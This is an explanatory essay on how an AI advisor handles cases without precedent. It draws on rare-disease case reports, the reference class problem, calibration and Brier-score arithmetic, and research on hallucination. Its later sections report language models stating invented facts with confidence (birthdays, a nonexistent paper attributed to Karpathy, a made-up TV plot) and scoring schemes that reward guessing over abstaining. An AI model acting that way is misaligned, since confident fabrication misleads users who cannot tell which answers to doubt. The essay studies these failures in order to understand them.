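# How an AI Advisor Should Respond When a User's Situation Has No Comparable Cases

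## Comparable cases and the ways they can be missing

An AI advisor is a language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that people ask for help with practical problems in medicine, law, engineering and daily life. Good advice usually rests on comparable cases, which are earlier cases with known outcomes that resemble the user's in the features that decide the outcome. Sometimes the advisor has none. Suppose a woman of 28 has both Wilson disease, in which copper builds up in the liver and brain, and tuberous sclerosis complex, in which benign growths form in several organs. She asks whether she can safely take an mTOR inhibitor, a drug that reduces activity in a growth pathway that is overactive in tuberous sclerosis. Doctors know a good deal about each disease, but a search turns up no account of a person with both who took the drug.

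The question is hypothetical, but it concerns a real woman, whose history Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Co-occurrence of Wilson disease and tuberous sclerosis complex in a Chinese patient*. They searched PubMed and Web of Science, two large indexes of scientific literature, without limits on language, and found no earlier patient with both diseases. The woman tolerated penicillamine, which removes copper, and carbamazepine controlled her seizures for years. Her condition did not call for an mTOR inhibitor. The report therefore gives an advisor one comparable case for a question about carbamazepine, but none for a question about mTOR inhibitors.

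### How earlier cases turn into advice

Doctors can rely on trials with many patients for common diseases, but for rare ones they often have only case reports, which are published accounts of one patient or a few. According to *Case reports describing treatments in the emergency medicine literature*, doctors first described AIDS in case reports, but gastric freezing, a treatment for bleeding ulcers that turned out badly, also began with them. A single case can show that something happens but not how often. Sparse records can also conflict. A European and an American database collect information on which drugs are safe for people with acute porphyria, a group of metabolic disorders in which many drugs can trigger attacks. According to *Acute porphyrias*, a drug's classification usually rests on a few reports, and the information is sometimes contradictory.

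Lawyers look for earlier decisions on similar facts, preferably from a court whose rulings bind the one that will hear the dispute, and then argue about whether the facts match. Engineers look through bug reports, accident investigations and test records. Their advantage over the other two professions is that they can often reproduce the fault.

A language model works differently from all of them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model is good at predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge body of text, and further training turns it into an assistant. To answer a question, the model uses those numbers to produce one piece after another. It does not look up cases, so it can produce an answer even when no matching case exists. Retrieval partly fills this gap by having a program search documents or records and give the results to the model before it answers. The advice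 can then draw on a report published after the model's training, such as the September 2026 report on the woman with two diseases, but only if the search finds the report and the model reads it correctly.

### Five situations behind an empty search

When an advisor finds nothing, the world may be in any of five states.

1. **Unprecedented.** No such case has occurred.
2. **Unrecorded.** A similar case occurred, but nobody wrote it down where others can read it.
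3. **Not found.** A record exists, but the model neither learned it in training nor found it by retrieval.
4. **New combination.** Each part of the case has precedent and the whole has none.
5. **Only apparently unusual.** The case is common and looks strange only to the user.

The labels can overlap, since a new combination may also be unprecedented or unrecorded. The separate label is useful because the advisor can see from it that there is material to work with.

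An advisor can rarely prove that a case is unprecedented, but it can sometimes estimate how many such cases exist. Xia and colleagues give a frequency of about 1 in 6,000 for tuberous sclerosis. For Wilson disease they cite figures from 1 in 45,000 up to 1 in 7,026, the last from recent genetic studies. If the two diseases occur independently, multiplying the rates gives between one person in 270 million and one in 42 million, or roughly 30 to 190 people in a world of eight billion. The estimate is crude because it ignores early deaths and people who carry the Wilson variants without falling ill. Still, it is well above zero, so the combination had very probably occurred before September 2026 without being recorded.

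The advice depends on whether comparable cases went unrecorded or never happened. Somebody may remember an unrecorded case, most likely at a specialist clinic or a patient registry, so the advisor should send the user's doctor there with a precise question. If the case is unprecedented, as with the first people to take a newly invented drug, nobody can tell the user how it turned out for others. The advisor then has to reason from how the drug and the disease work, say that it is doing so, and favour steps that the user and her doctor can reverse and that would show trouble early.

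A search can miss cases that somebody recorded. In *Use of case reports and the Adverse Event Reporting System*, Selvaraj, Chairez and colleagues (2013) looked for patients with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, who had developed hepatosplenic T-cell lymphoma, a rare and often fatal cancer. They searched two indexes of medical journals and the database in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of suspected side effects. They found 37 distinct patients, of whom 22 appeared in both kinds of source, 6 only in the journals and 9 only in the FDA database. A search of the journals alone would have missed about a quarter of the patients.

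Counting raw records would instead have overstated the number of cases, since the FDA files held 139 patient numbers for what proved to be 34 cases. Many records also left out the dose or the length of treatment. An advisor can find a report like that, but it may not supply a comparable case because it omits the features that decide the outcome.

Medical authors also miss records. *Strategies for Improving Case Reports Involving Patients With Rare Diseases* traces errors in newly published case reports to insufficient literature searches, so an advisor should trust a published claim of a "first reported case" only as much as the search behind it. An advisor that finds no comparable case should search again with different terms and in other kinds of records, then say where it searched. A search can support the claim "I found no report in PubMed" but not "No such case exists."

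New combinations of diseases are far more common than they sound. *Clinical and genetic spectrum of dual rare genetic diseases* puts the number of identified genetic diseases above 7,000, which makes about 24.5 million possible pairs, most of which cannot have much of a literature. It also cites estimates that 1 to 7% of patients who have their protein-coding DNA sequenced receive two or more genetic diagnoses. Having two genetic diseases is therefore unusual but not extraordinary, even though nearly every specific pair is extremely rare.

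For a new combination, the advisor should report what doctors know about each part and then consider how the parts could affect each other. Wilson disease has scarred the woman's liver, and the liver breaks down mTOR inhibitors, so the advisor should suggest that she raise this with her doctor before anyone settles on a dose. Such reasoning can identify the right risk to check, but it doesn't show that the harm will occur. *Multiple Sclerosis in a Person With Hirschprung's Disease* (Etemadifar, Shoeib and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with multiple sclerosis who had lost his whole colon because of Hirschsprung's disease, a condition in which parts of the bowel lack nerves. He was treated with dimethyl fumarate, whose side effects include nausea and abdominal pain, and he had neither. His result is mildly encouraging for the next such patient, though it comes from only one man.

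Some users' cases only look unusual. Someone who gives forty details about a rash, a lease or an error message may still have an ordinary problem. If so, the advisor should say that and answer the question, because treating an ordinary problem as unusual sends people to specialists they don't need.

Doctors made the reverse mistake with the woman who had two diseases. Her seizures began at 16, three years after she was diagnosed with Wilson disease, and her doctors attributed them to that disease. This was plausible, since Xia and colleagues cite figures showing that 6 to 8% of Wilson patients with neurological symptoms have epilepsy. But the seizures came back both times she tried to stop carbamazepine, although her copper treatment was working. She also had growths and pale patches on her skin that nobody recognised as signs of tuberous sclerosis until a hospital stay that began in December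 2024. Before an advisor tells a user that a case is ordinary, it should look for details that the ordinary explanation doesn't account for.

The five situations also arise outside medicine, though the right response changes. One example is a tenant who wants to mount a small plug-in solar panel on a balcony under a 1974 lease that forbids "alterations". Another is a developer whose web service has frozen once a day since a database driver upgrade on machines with a new processor.

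| Situation | The tenant's solar panel | The developer's hanging service |
|---|---|---|
| Unprecedented | The product is new and no dispute has arisen. Suggest asking the landlord for written consent before buying. | The driver came out this morning. Suggest going back to the old version and testing the new one on a copy. |
| Unrecorded | Landlords and tenants have settled such disputes privately. Suggest a tenants' association, whose staff may know the usual terms. | Another company fixed the fault and published nothing. Suggest asking the driver's maintainers, with logs. |
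| Not found | A tribunal has ruled on a "photovoltaic module" and the search used "solar panel". Search again in legal and technical terms. | A bug report exists under another error message in another project's tracker. Search by symptom and version number. |
| New combination | Courts have ruled on satellite dishes on balconies and on panels on roofs. Set out both, and say that joining them is an argument and not a ruling. | The driver runs well on old processors, and older drivers run well on the new one. Change one part at a time. |
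| Only apparently unusual | Another clause of the lease covers electrical equipment on balconies. Read the clause and answer. | The service opens database connections and never closes them. Explain the common fault and its repair. |

Unlike the tenant or the patient, the developer can produce the missing case in an afternoon by running the suspect combination on a spare machine. Law differs from the other two fields because a record can exist and still not count. A private settlement shows what people will accept, not what the law is, and a ruling from another country may match every fact without binding local courts. Lawyers call a question one of first impression when no court with authority over the matter has decided it, even if many courts elsewhere have.

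### Which features count

Any case can be described vaguely enough to have many comparable cases, or in enough detail to have none. The woman's seizures had comparable cases when described as "Wilson disease with seizures". A fuller description, with the skin signs and the relapses, fitted tuberous sclerosis, in which 80 to 90% of patients have epilepsy. There were no comparable cases with both diagnoses together.

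A reference class is the group of earlier cases used to estimate a probability for the present case, and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing one the reference class problem. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) use the example of an insurer who wants the chance that a customer, Alice, will die within a year. The class of people identical to Alice in every way is empty, so the insurer has to ignore some of her features, and the death rate depends on which ones. Formally, the problem arises when a person belongs to two classes S₁ and S₂, neither of which contains the other, and the outcome F has a different frequency in each: Pr(F | S₁) ≠ Pr(F | S₂). Data on people in both classes would help, but often there are none.

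Roth and Tolbert also retell a puzzle about a rodeo attended by 1,000 people, only 10 of whom paid. The crowd includes ten Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout there. The chance that he didn't pay is 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on whether he is classed as an attendee, a Boy Scout or a Canadian. In this example, though, Alfred must have paid. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so one of them must be both a scout and a Canadian. Real data rarely allow such a deduction, and the philosophical point about the choice of class still holds, but an advisor should check whether the known facts already settle a case before calling it open.

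The word "first" is ambiguous in the same way in medical journals. Etemadifar and colleagues present their patient as the first *sporadic* case of multiple sclerosis with Hirschsprung's disease, meaning that no relative has either condition. In 2014, other researchers had already described a family with both conditions and found a mutation in a gene called EDNRB that might explain them. Nobody can say yet whether that family is a comparable case for the man, because he has had no genetic test.

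Hájek (2007) makes the strongest claim about the problem in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, arguing that it affects every account of probability that gives any guidance. It clearly affects accounts that define probability as frequency, since a frequency needs a group. Hájek argues that it also affects accounts that treat probability as a degree of belief, or credence, even though a credence seems to need no group. Devanesan (2023) applies this argument to medicine in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*. If the theory permits any consistent set of beliefs, a person may put the chance that the sun explodes tomorrow at 99%, as long as they put the chance that it doesn't at 1%, and such a theory can't help a doctor. If the theory instead ties belief to evidence, that evidence arrives as frequencies in groups, so the doctor still has to choose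 a group.

Devanesan's example is close to the woman's question. Doctors know the effect of drug A and the effect of drug B, but a patient takes both and nobody knows how they interact. The effects may add up, cancel out or do harm. Devanesan argues that no credence is rational to adopt in this case, because there is no procedure for getting one. Devanesan does not conclude that all judgments about single cases are irrational; everyday decisions depend on them. Hájek's remedy is to treat every probability as conditional on some description. This removes the puzzle about which number is the true one, but somebody who has to act must still choose the description.

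Thorn, in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, disputes that the problem is so serious. Thorn objects that people who call it decisive typically only describe it, and that Hájek's doubts depend on peculiarities of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's theory. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Read literally, the narrowest class is the person alone, where the frequency is 0 or 1 and nobody knows which. Thorn thinks this calls for a better rule. Henry Kyburg had already offered one, which keeps precise figures for a wide group when the figures for a narrower group are merely vaguer. If 25% of Californians hold a degree and the rate in southern California is somewhere between 10 and 40%, then 25% remains a fair estimate for a southern Californian.

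Overlapping groups are harder, and Reichenbach advised drawing no conclusion in such cases. Thorn disagrees in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*. If the outcome has frequency a in one class and b in the other, he estimates its probability for someone in both as ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)). This is the result of drawing one member from each class, keeping only the pairs in which both or neither have the outcome, and finding the share in which both do. Suppose 60% of residents in south-facing flats own a car, and 40% of residents on the third floor do. For Robert, who lives in a south-facing flat on the third floor, the formula gives 50%, which seems sensible.

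The formula does much worse on two drugs. If each drug harms 10% of the people who take it, the formula gives 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.81), a risk of about 1.2% for a person who takes both. Few doctors would believe that a second risky drug makes the first one safer. The formula treats each low rate as further evidence that the person will be fine, which may suit facts about who owns a car but not causes that can add up. Thorn offers the method only where nobody has useful figures for a narrower group. But in Devanesan's example, nobody knows how the two causes interact, and that cannot be calculated from their separate frequencies. Devanesan has the stronger argument on this point, at least for medicine.

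Roth and Tolbert take a middle position, accepting the problem for a single prediction but denying that it builds up over many. Suppose two statistical models fit the data on every group anyone has checked but still differ by more than 5 points on many patients. Statisticians can split those patients by which model gives the higher risk and take the larger group. The models' average predictions for that group differ by more than 5 points, so at least one must be more than 2.5 points from the real rate. The data show which, and statisticians correct that model and repeat the process. In Roth and Tolbert's illustration, about 800 rounds and 34,000 data points bring the two models within 5 points of each other on 95% of cases. This helps a hospital with thousands of patients but not the woman, because the method needs groups large enough to have a measurable rate, and she may well be among the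 other 5%.

Sometimes people judge by the wrong feature when the right one is in plain view. Roth and Tolbert recall the historian John Hope Franklin, a Black member of a Washington club where most of the attendants were Black. A white woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. She assumed he was an attendant because of his race, even though every attendant wore a uniform.

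An advisor that says "there are no comparable cases" should therefore also say which features it matched and which it had to drop. It could tell the woman that doctors have given mTOR inhibitors to people with tuberous sclerosis, that its search found no such patients who also had Wilson disease, and that the difference most likely to matter is her liver.

### Why good average calibration can mislead

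Choosing the group matters just as much when researchers measure whether an advisor's confidence deserves trust. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often one is right: of the claims a well-calibrated advisor makes at 80%, 80% are true. Overconfidence is confidence, stated or implied, above the rate at which the answers are right. A common measure of the quality of stated probabilities is the Brier score, which for one answer is

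(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Researchers average it over all the questions, and lower is better. An answer given at 90% costs 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Always saying 50% costs 0.25 whatever happens. Over many questions a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability each time, so bluffing does not pay.

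Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 95 familiar and 5 unfamiliar, and has 86.5% confidence in every answer. It gets 90% of the familiar questions right and 20% of the unfamiliar ones, which averages 85.5 + 1 = 86.5 right answers.

| Questions | Share answered correctly | Stated confidence | Error in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 familiar | 90% | 86.5% | 3.5 points too low |
| 5 unfamiliar | 20% | 86.5% | 66.5 points too high |
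| All 100 | 86.5% | 86.5% | none |

The model is perfectly calibrated overall, but its answers to unfamiliar questions are wrong four times in five, even though they sound almost certain.

The Brier score only slightly penalizes using the same confidence for every question. The model that does this scores about 0.117, while a model with the same answers that assigned 90% confidence to the familiar questions and 20% to the unfamiliar ones would score about 0.094. If only one question in a hundred were unfamiliar, the gap would shrink to about 0.005, which a developer comparing two models could easily overlook. On the five unfamiliar questions alone, the first model scores 0.60 and the second 0.16, and 0.60 is far worse than the score from assigning 50% every time.

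A model can also abstain, which means giving no answer, for example by saying "I don't know" or by choosing "insufficient information" on a test. A hedged answer is an answer with a statement that it may be wrong. If the model abstained on the five unfamiliar questions, it would avoid four wrong answers but lose one right one, and 90% of the answers it did give would be correct. Adding the same hedge to all 100 answers would help users very little, because they couldn't tell which five it was about.

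One fix is to require calibration within each group as well as on average. Roth and Tolbert describe a version of this called multicalibration, in which a model's average prediction must match the average outcome in every reference class on a list. This is achievable, but someone has to choose the classes, and the rarer the rarest class is, the more data the method needs. It cannot work directly for unprecedented cases, because there are no known outcomes to compare predictions with. Researchers have to test the model instead on rare cases whose outcomes are known but were not available to it.

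## Why language models answer unfamiliar questions with confidence

A language model with no comparable case to draw on often gives a specific answer instead of saying that it has none. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls. Researchers call plausible false statements like these hallucinations.

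Language models are trained in two stages. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue any piece of writing, and post-training turns it into an assistant. An explanation of confident wrong answers has to cover how they arise in pretraining and why post-training doesn't remove them.

### Facts that follow no pattern

Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, because birthdays are arbitrary facts that don't follow from rules the way sums do. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a base model that predicts text well must get some arbitrary facts wrong, even if its training data contain no errors, and they calculated a minimum rate for these errors.

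The calculation uses an estimate that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 10 of them belong to species she saw only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 10%. This is because the species of those 10 birds do not appear among the other 99 sightings, so each of the 10 would have been a new species if she had seen it last.

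Kalai and colleagues apply the same idea to training data. They call a question a singleton if the data answer it exactly once, not counting "I don't know", and define the singleton rate as

sr = number of singletons / number of training examples

Suppose the data contain ten statements about birthdays. Five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two each give the birthday of a different obscure person. The singleton rate is 20%, because two of the ten statements are about people mentioned only once. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of further birthday statements would concern people who are not in the data at all. If users ask about people as often as the text mentions them, about 20% of their questions will too. A base model imitates text in which a date normally follows, so it answers these questions with a date, which is almost always wrong because there are 365 to choose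 from. It will therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may well have memorised the two singletons themselves, but their share of the data indicates how much is missing.

The exact result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, E is 364, so the second term subtracts about half a percentage point. With 100 million examples, the third term subtracts about 1.5 points, which leaves a minimum error rate of 18% for a calibrated model. With only 10,000 examples, it subtracts 90 points, and the formula no longer guarantees any errors. Kalai and colleagues also describe a training method whose error rate is at most about sr when N is large, so these assumptions can't support a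 much higher minimum.

In this formula, δ measures calibration by comparing how often the model produces the statements to which it gives a high probability with how often those statements occur in its training text. Calibration here does not refer to a percentage that the model states to a user. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because if the two frequencies differed, simply rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

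The result therefore does not make hallucination inevitable. A program could look up answers in a database, do sums with a calculator and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never be wrong, but it would be badly calibrated in this sense, because "I don't know" would appear far more often in its answers than in the text.

Kalai and colleagues compare the base model's errors when writing statements with its errors when judging them. As a judge, the model accepts any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability, and it judges equal numbers of true statements and random false ones. They prove that the error rate for writing is at least about twice the error rate for judging. On birthdays missing from the data, the model can only guess, so it is wrong half the time when judging and nearly always when writing. The argument also covers questions that follow a pattern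 the model is bad at learning. For example, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, counted letters reliably.

The formula for singletons rests on strong assumptions: each correct answer is random, independent of the others and can be written only one way, the training data contain no errors, and users' questions have the same frequencies as those in the data. Errors in the data or a different mix of questions would probably make the model do worse, though it could do better where facts follow patterns. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for errors about facts that follow rules, or about facts that the data repeat, such as the titles of published articles. Models have often invented article titles anyway, which their theorem does not explain. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may be too small to store all the titles.

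Neither paper proves the inference that the result for facts seen once extends to cases never seen. A missing birthday exists but is absent from the training data, so it is more like an unrecorded case than an unprecedented one. The outcome of an unprecedented case may also follow rules. Whether the woman with Wilson disease and tuberous sclerosis can tolerate an mTOR inhibitor depends partly on how her liver breaks down the drug, so a model that has learned pharmacology should do better than a random guess. The inference is most convincing where the outcome depends on something that no known rule predicts. Even then, the singleton rate gives an average over many questions and cannot show which answer is wrong.

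*Innovation* (2026) comes closer to the situation of an advisor, because its bound depends on how often a model produces statements that were not in its training data. Let U be the set of such statements, K a cap on how many of them are true, and q the chance that the bound fails. Then

hallucination rate ≥ (share of output that is in U) × (1 − K/(q|U|))

If there are a million unseen statements, at most 1,000 of them are true, and q is 5%, the last factor is 0.98, so at least 98% of what the model adds to its data is false. This holds whether or not the model is calibrated. An advisor facing an unprecedented case has to go beyond its data. But the theorem also assumes, roughly, that the data provide no evidence about which unseen statements are true, and medical or legal knowledge is meant to provide such evidence.

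Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran the first experiments on the relationship between false output and facts that appear only once in the training data. They first trained bigram models, which choose each word based only on the previous one, on 10,000 film records. As the share of facts that appeared once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records in the output rose from about 0 to about 50%. They found the same tendency in T5 and GPT-2, two older families of language models, after training them further on invented biographies.

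They also made some models miscalibrated on purpose. Repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training cut hallucinations by roughly 40% in the smallest T5 model, apparently because the model then produced the repeated facts more often and doubtful ones less often. In GPT-2, late repetition increased hallucinations, while early repetition reduced them by 8 to 10%. The experiments are good evidence that rare facts cause errors in small models under controlled conditions, but they don't give a rate for current assistants, because the strength of the effect varied between models. Kalai and Vempala also reviewed the paper, so a test by people with no stake in the theory would be useful.

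### Scoring that rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to stop guessing, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing never lowers the expected score. Even a guess at a stranger's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

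The model in the earlier example, with 5 unfamiliar questions among 100, would score 86.5 points by answering everything and 85.5 by abstaining on those five. Abstaining would be better for its users but lower its leaderboard rank. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still has the higher expected score when a search finds nothing.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine scored answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The nine included GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests software repair. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing false statements. Kalai and colleagues propose taking off points for errors and stating in each question how confident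 a model should be before it answers.

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show how much of real assistants' behaviour comes from benchmarks, because developers can train a model on other rewards and report the benchmark scores afterwards. Right-or-wrong scoring causes trouble when it gives an honest abstention the same score as an error, but it isn't harmful in itself. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports that a two-valued reward for factual correctness reduced errors in Qwen3-8B, a small model.

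*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) identifies another cause in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. If people prefer answers that sound sure, the assistant learns to sound sure whether or not it is right. This would explain the tone of wrong answers better than benchmark scoring does, since a multiple-choice test records only a letter and hedging doesn't affect the score.

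OpenAI's figures for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, fit either explanation. The model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. But Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that training on human preferences reduces some false statements, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. This training can apparently correct errors that are common in the data while making a model overconfident about rare matters.

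### Habits learned from unfamiliar examples

Much of post-training consists of fine-tuning, in which developers train the base model further on a smaller set of examples, often questions with example answers. Some of those answers depend on facts that the base model never learned. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) propose that the model can't connect these questions with their answers, but can still improve its training score by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions usually look like. They call the result a "blind guess", meaning the single pattern of answers that scores best across all the unfamiliar examples, regardless of the question. They predicted that a model would fall back on this pattern whenever a user's question was unfamiliar.

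They tested the idea on Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and measured how unfamiliar a question was by how badly the base model answered it. In one experiment, they trained two versions of the model on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. The first version's training examples had all four letters equally often as answers, while in the second version's examples the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. Both versions did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first spread its answers evenly over the four letters and the second moved towards B and C.

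Kang and colleagues also used trivia questions with short written answers. A model trained on the correct answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A second model, trained to answer "I don't know" to the unfamiliar examples, gave that reply more often as questions became less familiar. A third model was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but they were assigned to examples at random, and how often it abstained did not depend on how familiar the question was. The difference between the second and third models therefore came from which examples had the "I don't know" answers. This is strong evidence for the model and tasks that they tried.

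In another experiment, Kang and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning, giving 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one and varying only the reward for abstaining. A random guess among four options earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average, which is better than abstaining if abstaining earns −3 points but worse if it earns 0. The model trained with −3 for abstaining guessed on unfamiliar questions, and the one trained with 0 abstained. The experiment produced the effect of scoring that Kalai and colleagues inferred from the rules of benchmarks.

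The habit can also shape long answers. Kang and colleagues took a model fine-tuned on plot summaries and asked it about *Sam and Friends*, a television puppet show. The model described a small, yellow, furry dog who lived with a boy named Jimmy. It had learned to write summaries full of names and details, and it wrote one here without the facts. An advisor fine-tuned on assured answers to difficult medical questions might give an assured answer to a case it can't assess, though Kang and colleagues did not test medical advice.

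Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account covers entirely unfamiliar questions better than partly familiar ones. This is a serious limit for an advisor, because a new combination of familiar elements is partly familiar. A model may have learned a great deal about Wilson disease and about tuberous sclerosis but nothing about the two together, and the account does not predict whether the model will combine what it has learned, abstain or fall back on a habit. Kang and colleagues also used Llama 2, which dates from 2023, and fine-tuned each model for a single task. Current assistants go through many more kinds of training, which could teach them several competing habits.

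### Recognising a name without having the answer

Researchers can also look inside a model for the point at which it answers or declines. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which become active for one recognisable kind of text. They asked two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

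For all four kinds of names, some features were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. One feature responded to LeBron James and another to Wilson Brown, a made-up player. To test whether the features affected the answers, the researchers strengthened or removed them while the model ran. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the smaller Gemma model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and when they removed it, the model declined much less often. Strengthening the "known" feature led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. The researchers found similar but weaker effects in the larger Gemma and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

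The features came from the base model but controlled refusals in the chat version, so fine-tuning seems to have put an existing signal to a new use. The signal works partly by changing attention, which carries information from one part of a text to another. When the "unknown" feature is strong, the parts of the model that normally retrieve facts about a name attend less to that name.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given an unfinished sentence about the sport of Michael Batkin, an unknown name, Claude completed it with "pickleball" when working as a base model. As an assistant, it apologised and said it had no record of him. The researchers found features that represent being unable to answer, which are active by default when a user asks the assistant a question. Familiar names such as Michael Jordan activate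 other features that suppress this default, and the assistant then answers. When the researchers artificially strengthened the suppressing features for Batkin, the assistant named a sport seemingly at random.

The mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Features for known names were active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper by him too. The error was therefore partly a failure to abstain, because the model recognised Karpathy's name but had no paper to go with it.

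The researchers changed the features and saw the answers change, which is better evidence of cause than a correlation. The evidence is still incomplete. Anthropic's researchers often had to change features far beyond their normal strength, and strengthening the features for unknown names was not enough to make Claude decline to answer about Michael Jordan. Ferrando and colleagues warn that their findings may apply only to recalling facts. Both groups studied models much weaker than the best assistants of late 2026.

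An unfamiliar case could trigger the same failure. "Wilson disease", "tuberous sclerosis" and "mTOR inhibitor" are names a large model has seen many times. Each could help suppress the default refusal, while nothing in the model detects that the combination is new. This is a hypothesis, since neither group tested whole cases, but the Karpathy error shows that a familiar name can lead a model to answer a question when it doesn't know the answer.

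Anthropic's researchers also found that Claude can activate features for a familiar diagnosis that the question never names, which could contribute to such a failure. When a question described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and abnormal liver tests, Claude activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The same features might become active if an unusual patient had these symptoms for another reason. The researchers didn't examine whether this would also suppress a refusal.

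A familiar format may have a similar effect. Helmholtz HZI's *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, which covers a test using invented bacteria names, points out that species names follow such rigid rules that a made-up one can look real to a model or a human reader.

Ferrando and colleagues have some evidence against this hypothesis. Their "unknown" feature responded to "20 Angry Men" and to a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine", though every word in those titles is common, so familiar words do not always hide an unfamiliar combination. But a model that has often seen the fixed title "12 Angry Men" can detect a small change to it, whereas a patient's history has no standard wording. Researchers could test the hypothesis by asking a model about pairs of well-known diseases, including some pairs with published cases and some without, and checking whether the features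 that govern refusal respond to the difference.

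## Evidence from medicine: rare diseases and incomplete information

Unprecedented cases have no known outcomes, so medical researchers test models on substitutes. Some use rare diseases, which have only a few comparable cases. Others use questions that leave out the right answer or some of the patient's details. A model could do well on all of these tests and still mislead the woman with Wilson disease and tuberous sclerosis.

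### Confidence on ordinary questions

Results on ordinary exam questions give a baseline. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, took 655 multiple-choice questions from licensing exams in five specialties and had GPT-4 reword each one twice, which made 1,965. They asked 12 models to pick an answer and to divide 100% of confidence among the four options. These are six of the 12:

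| Model | Answers right | Mean confidence | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 69.7% | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 63.0% | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4 | 66.0% | 84.1% | 84.5% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63.4% | 57.3% | 59.5% | 53.6% |
| Gemini | 59.1% | 86.5% | 87.2% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 75.5% | 74.4% | 76.4% |

GPT-4o was underconfident by about 11 points on average, while Qwen2-7B, a small model, was overconfident by about 30. Across all 12 models, the less accurate ones tended to be more confident.

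The last two columns matter more to a user with a single question. The 12 models averaged 76.1% confidence when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. The largest gap was 5.4 points, for GPT-4o, according to the abstract, but the full results show 5.9 for Llama 3 70B. Qwen2-7B was slightly more confident when it was wrong. If a model's average confidence is too high, a developer could lower all its percentages, but users still couldn't tell which answers to doubt.

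All 12 models are well behind those now in use. The instructions also required the four percentages to add up to 100, so a model could not report that none of the options looked right.

### Rare diseases

Most doctors see only a few patients with any given rare disease, whereas a model may have learned from every published report of it. Models could therefore help most with rare diseases. Researchers at West China Hospital tested this in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), using admission records of 158 patients with nine rare blood diseases. The records had never been public, so the models could not have memorised them. The researchers removed the diagnoses and asked seven models to list the ten most likely ones for each patient. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, did best, with the right disease on its list in 70.3% of cases.

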